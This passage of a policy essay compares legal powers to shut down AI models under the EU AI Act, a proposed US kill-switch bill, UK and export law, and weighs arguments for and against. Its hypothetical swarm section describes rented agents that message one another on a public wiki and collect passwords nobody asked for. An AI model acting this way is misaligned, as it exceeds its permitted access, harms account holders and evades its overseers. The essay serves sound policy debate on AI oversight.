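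The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that was written for AI and is in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

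Before ordering a withdrawal, the Commission must find it "necessary and appropriate", and it may start with what the Act calls a structured dialogue. Developers have a right to be heard and can challenge decisions in the EU's courts. Product-safety regulators follow a similar procedure. The process has no fixed timetable and would probably take weeks. A withdrawn model would no longer be supplied in the EU, but its developer could keep running it elsewhere.

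Other parts of the Act require high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, to have a stop button or something similar that lets a person halt them. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. Like Lieu's bill, the Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

Most rules for advanced AI are about planning and disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the same measures recur in US state bills and foreign laws, including a written safety plan, publication of that plan and an assessment of the model's risks. A safety plan may describe how the company would stop a model, but it doesn't give any official the power to order a shutdown.

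| | US export controls | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | UK emergency law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; used in June 2026 | In a House committee | Not yet a bill | In force; no kill switch planned | In force for general-purpose models |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | Ministers | European Commission |
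| Trigger | National security or foreign policy | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency, undefined | Threat of serious damage | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate |
| What must stop | Access for the people or countries named | Anything from one account to the model | The dangerous model | Whatever the regulations specify | Supply of the model in the EU |
| How fast | As the order specifies | No deadline in the bill | Immediately | As the regulations specify | No fixed timetable |
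| Who reviews it | Courts, to a very limited extent | The secretary, then an appeals court | Not specified | Parliament and the courts | EU courts |
| Whom it reaches | Whoever exports the model | Large companies that run and sell covered models | AI developers | Anyone in the UK, including site owners | Model developers |

### One swarm in three countries

Suppose a Canadian customer rents a group of agents from a company in San Francisco, which runs the model in Oregon. The agents' sandboxes are in Frankfurt. The agents leave one another messages on a hobbyists' wiki hosted in Britain, and eventually the messages include working passwords that nobody asked the agents to collect.

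If the Kill Switch Act were in force, the US government could, without German or British help, order the company to suspend the customer's account, and every agent in the group would stop. California's own plan would probably cover the company too, though the company's lawyers might dispute the state's authority over chips in Oregon. The European Commission would be in a weaker position, because the model, its developer and the customer are all outside the EU and only the sandboxes are inside.

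The US order would leave behind the programs already running in Frankfurt and the passwords on the wiki.

| Part | Who could order it to stop | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Model in Oregon | US government, if the bill passes; perhaps California | Programs in the sandboxes; the messages |
| Sandboxes in Frankfurt | A German court, if prosecutors suspect a crime | The agents, which may get new sandboxes |
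| Messages in Britain | A British court, or ministers in an emergency | The agents, without that channel |

The sandbox company and the wiki's owner could also act without an order, so governments would mainly need one another for information. If British police found the passwords first, the wiki's records would lead them to Frankfurt, and the sandbox company's records might lead to San Francisco. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty with about 80 members including these four countries, gives each member a 24-hour contact point. Through it, one country can ask another to preserve computer data before it disappears, which would matter a great deal with short-lived sandboxes. British police can't demand data directly from a service provider in an EU country, but since August 2026 authorities in most EU countries have been able to do so in one another's countries, with a deadline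 of ten days, or eight hours in an emergency.

These arrangements let countries share evidence, but they don't let one country switch off a model in another. The British would have to persuade the US government to issue an order, and Lieu's bill gives foreign governments no formal way to ask for one. Writing to the company might well be quicker. In botnet cases, police have dealt with this problem by acting on the same day, each force against the machines in its own country. They had a court's permission where they changed files on victims' computers.

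A shutdown would be much harder if the customer downloaded an open model and ran it on rented chips in Frankfurt. No American company could then be given the order, so the shutdown would depend on German authorities and the firm that owns the chips. If the chips were in a country that refused to help, other governments could only block connections, put pressure on suppliers or negotiate.

### The case for an emergency power

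The events of June and July are the best argument for the bill, even though its wording would not have covered them. OpenAI's staff knew about the message board and let the run continue. A company that stops a run disrupts its own research, while much of the harm from continuing may fall on people outside the company. An official has no research to lose and may find it easier to order a shutdown. But officials can act only on what the company reports, so this power is of little use unless the company reports quickly.

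Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that no law guarantees that the companies can shut down their systems. Requiring that ability is much less controversial than deciding who may order a shutdown. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement, but a voter can support it without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to have a say in when systems are shut down.

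The sponsors also argue that the government already shuts models down, but does it badly. In their announcement, they complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill would instead provide a list of triggers, a range of milder steps, a report to Congress and a route to court. It would not repeal the export power, so a government that disliked these checks could keep using the older law.

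Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial case for shutdown controls, saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that customers will trust agents more if somebody can stop them. This is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier, but the bank would presumably want to control its own agents and might not want a government to be able to turn them off.

### The case against

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object in the legal publication Lawfare that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill names who decides and lists what they could switch off, but it is much less precise about when they could do so. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described a loss of control as a risky action that the developer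 did not intend, but the bill's general definition doesn't mention risk. Under that definition, a coding agent that is told to fix one bug but decides to tidy up the whole program has arguably pursued an unintended goal.

Proportionality is supposed to deal with such cases, and a court might enforce it, but only after the shutdown. Suppose officials misread a report and shut down a model, and its customers lose $20 million a day. If the company appeals at once and the secretary takes the full five days, the mistake will have cost $100 million, which is the bill's threshold for a damaging incident. The order also has no expiry date. It would be better for the order to lapse after, say, three days unless a judge extended it, which would still leave time to contain a swarm.

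Hospitals and businesses may depend on the same model as the swarm. McEachran warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. In June, Anthropic's customers lost two models because of a concern about what some users might do with them. When the department writes its rules, Lieu's bill would have it consider the danger to critical infrastructure and ways of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, but neither appears in the part about emergency orders. Suspending only the swarm's accounts would let hospitals and businesses keep using the model, if the developer can tell which accounts belong to the swarm.

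An administration could use the power to shut down a company's main product to put pressure on the company. Under the bill, a member of the president's cabinet would decide after consulting two other presidential appointees. An administration could use a minor incident to punish a company it disliked, or ignore a serious one at a company it favoured. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is meant to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This is a reason to want the technical judgement to come from people whom the White House can't easily overrule, though it isn't evidence that anyone has misused a shutdown order. The requirement to tell Congress is a weaker safeguard than it could be, because the bill sets no deadline for the report.

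The switch itself might also be dangerous. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this argument in its title, and Nvidia made a similar one about switches in chips. The objection is strongest against a button that the government could press remotely, since anyone who broke into that system could shut down every covered model. Lieu's bill doesn't require such a button. Officials would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out. An attacker would therefore have to forge a convincing order, and staff should be able to expose most forgeries by calling back a known number. The company's own shutdown tool still needs strong protection, because an intruder who controlled it could cause the same outage without an order, or disable the tool just before the company needed it.
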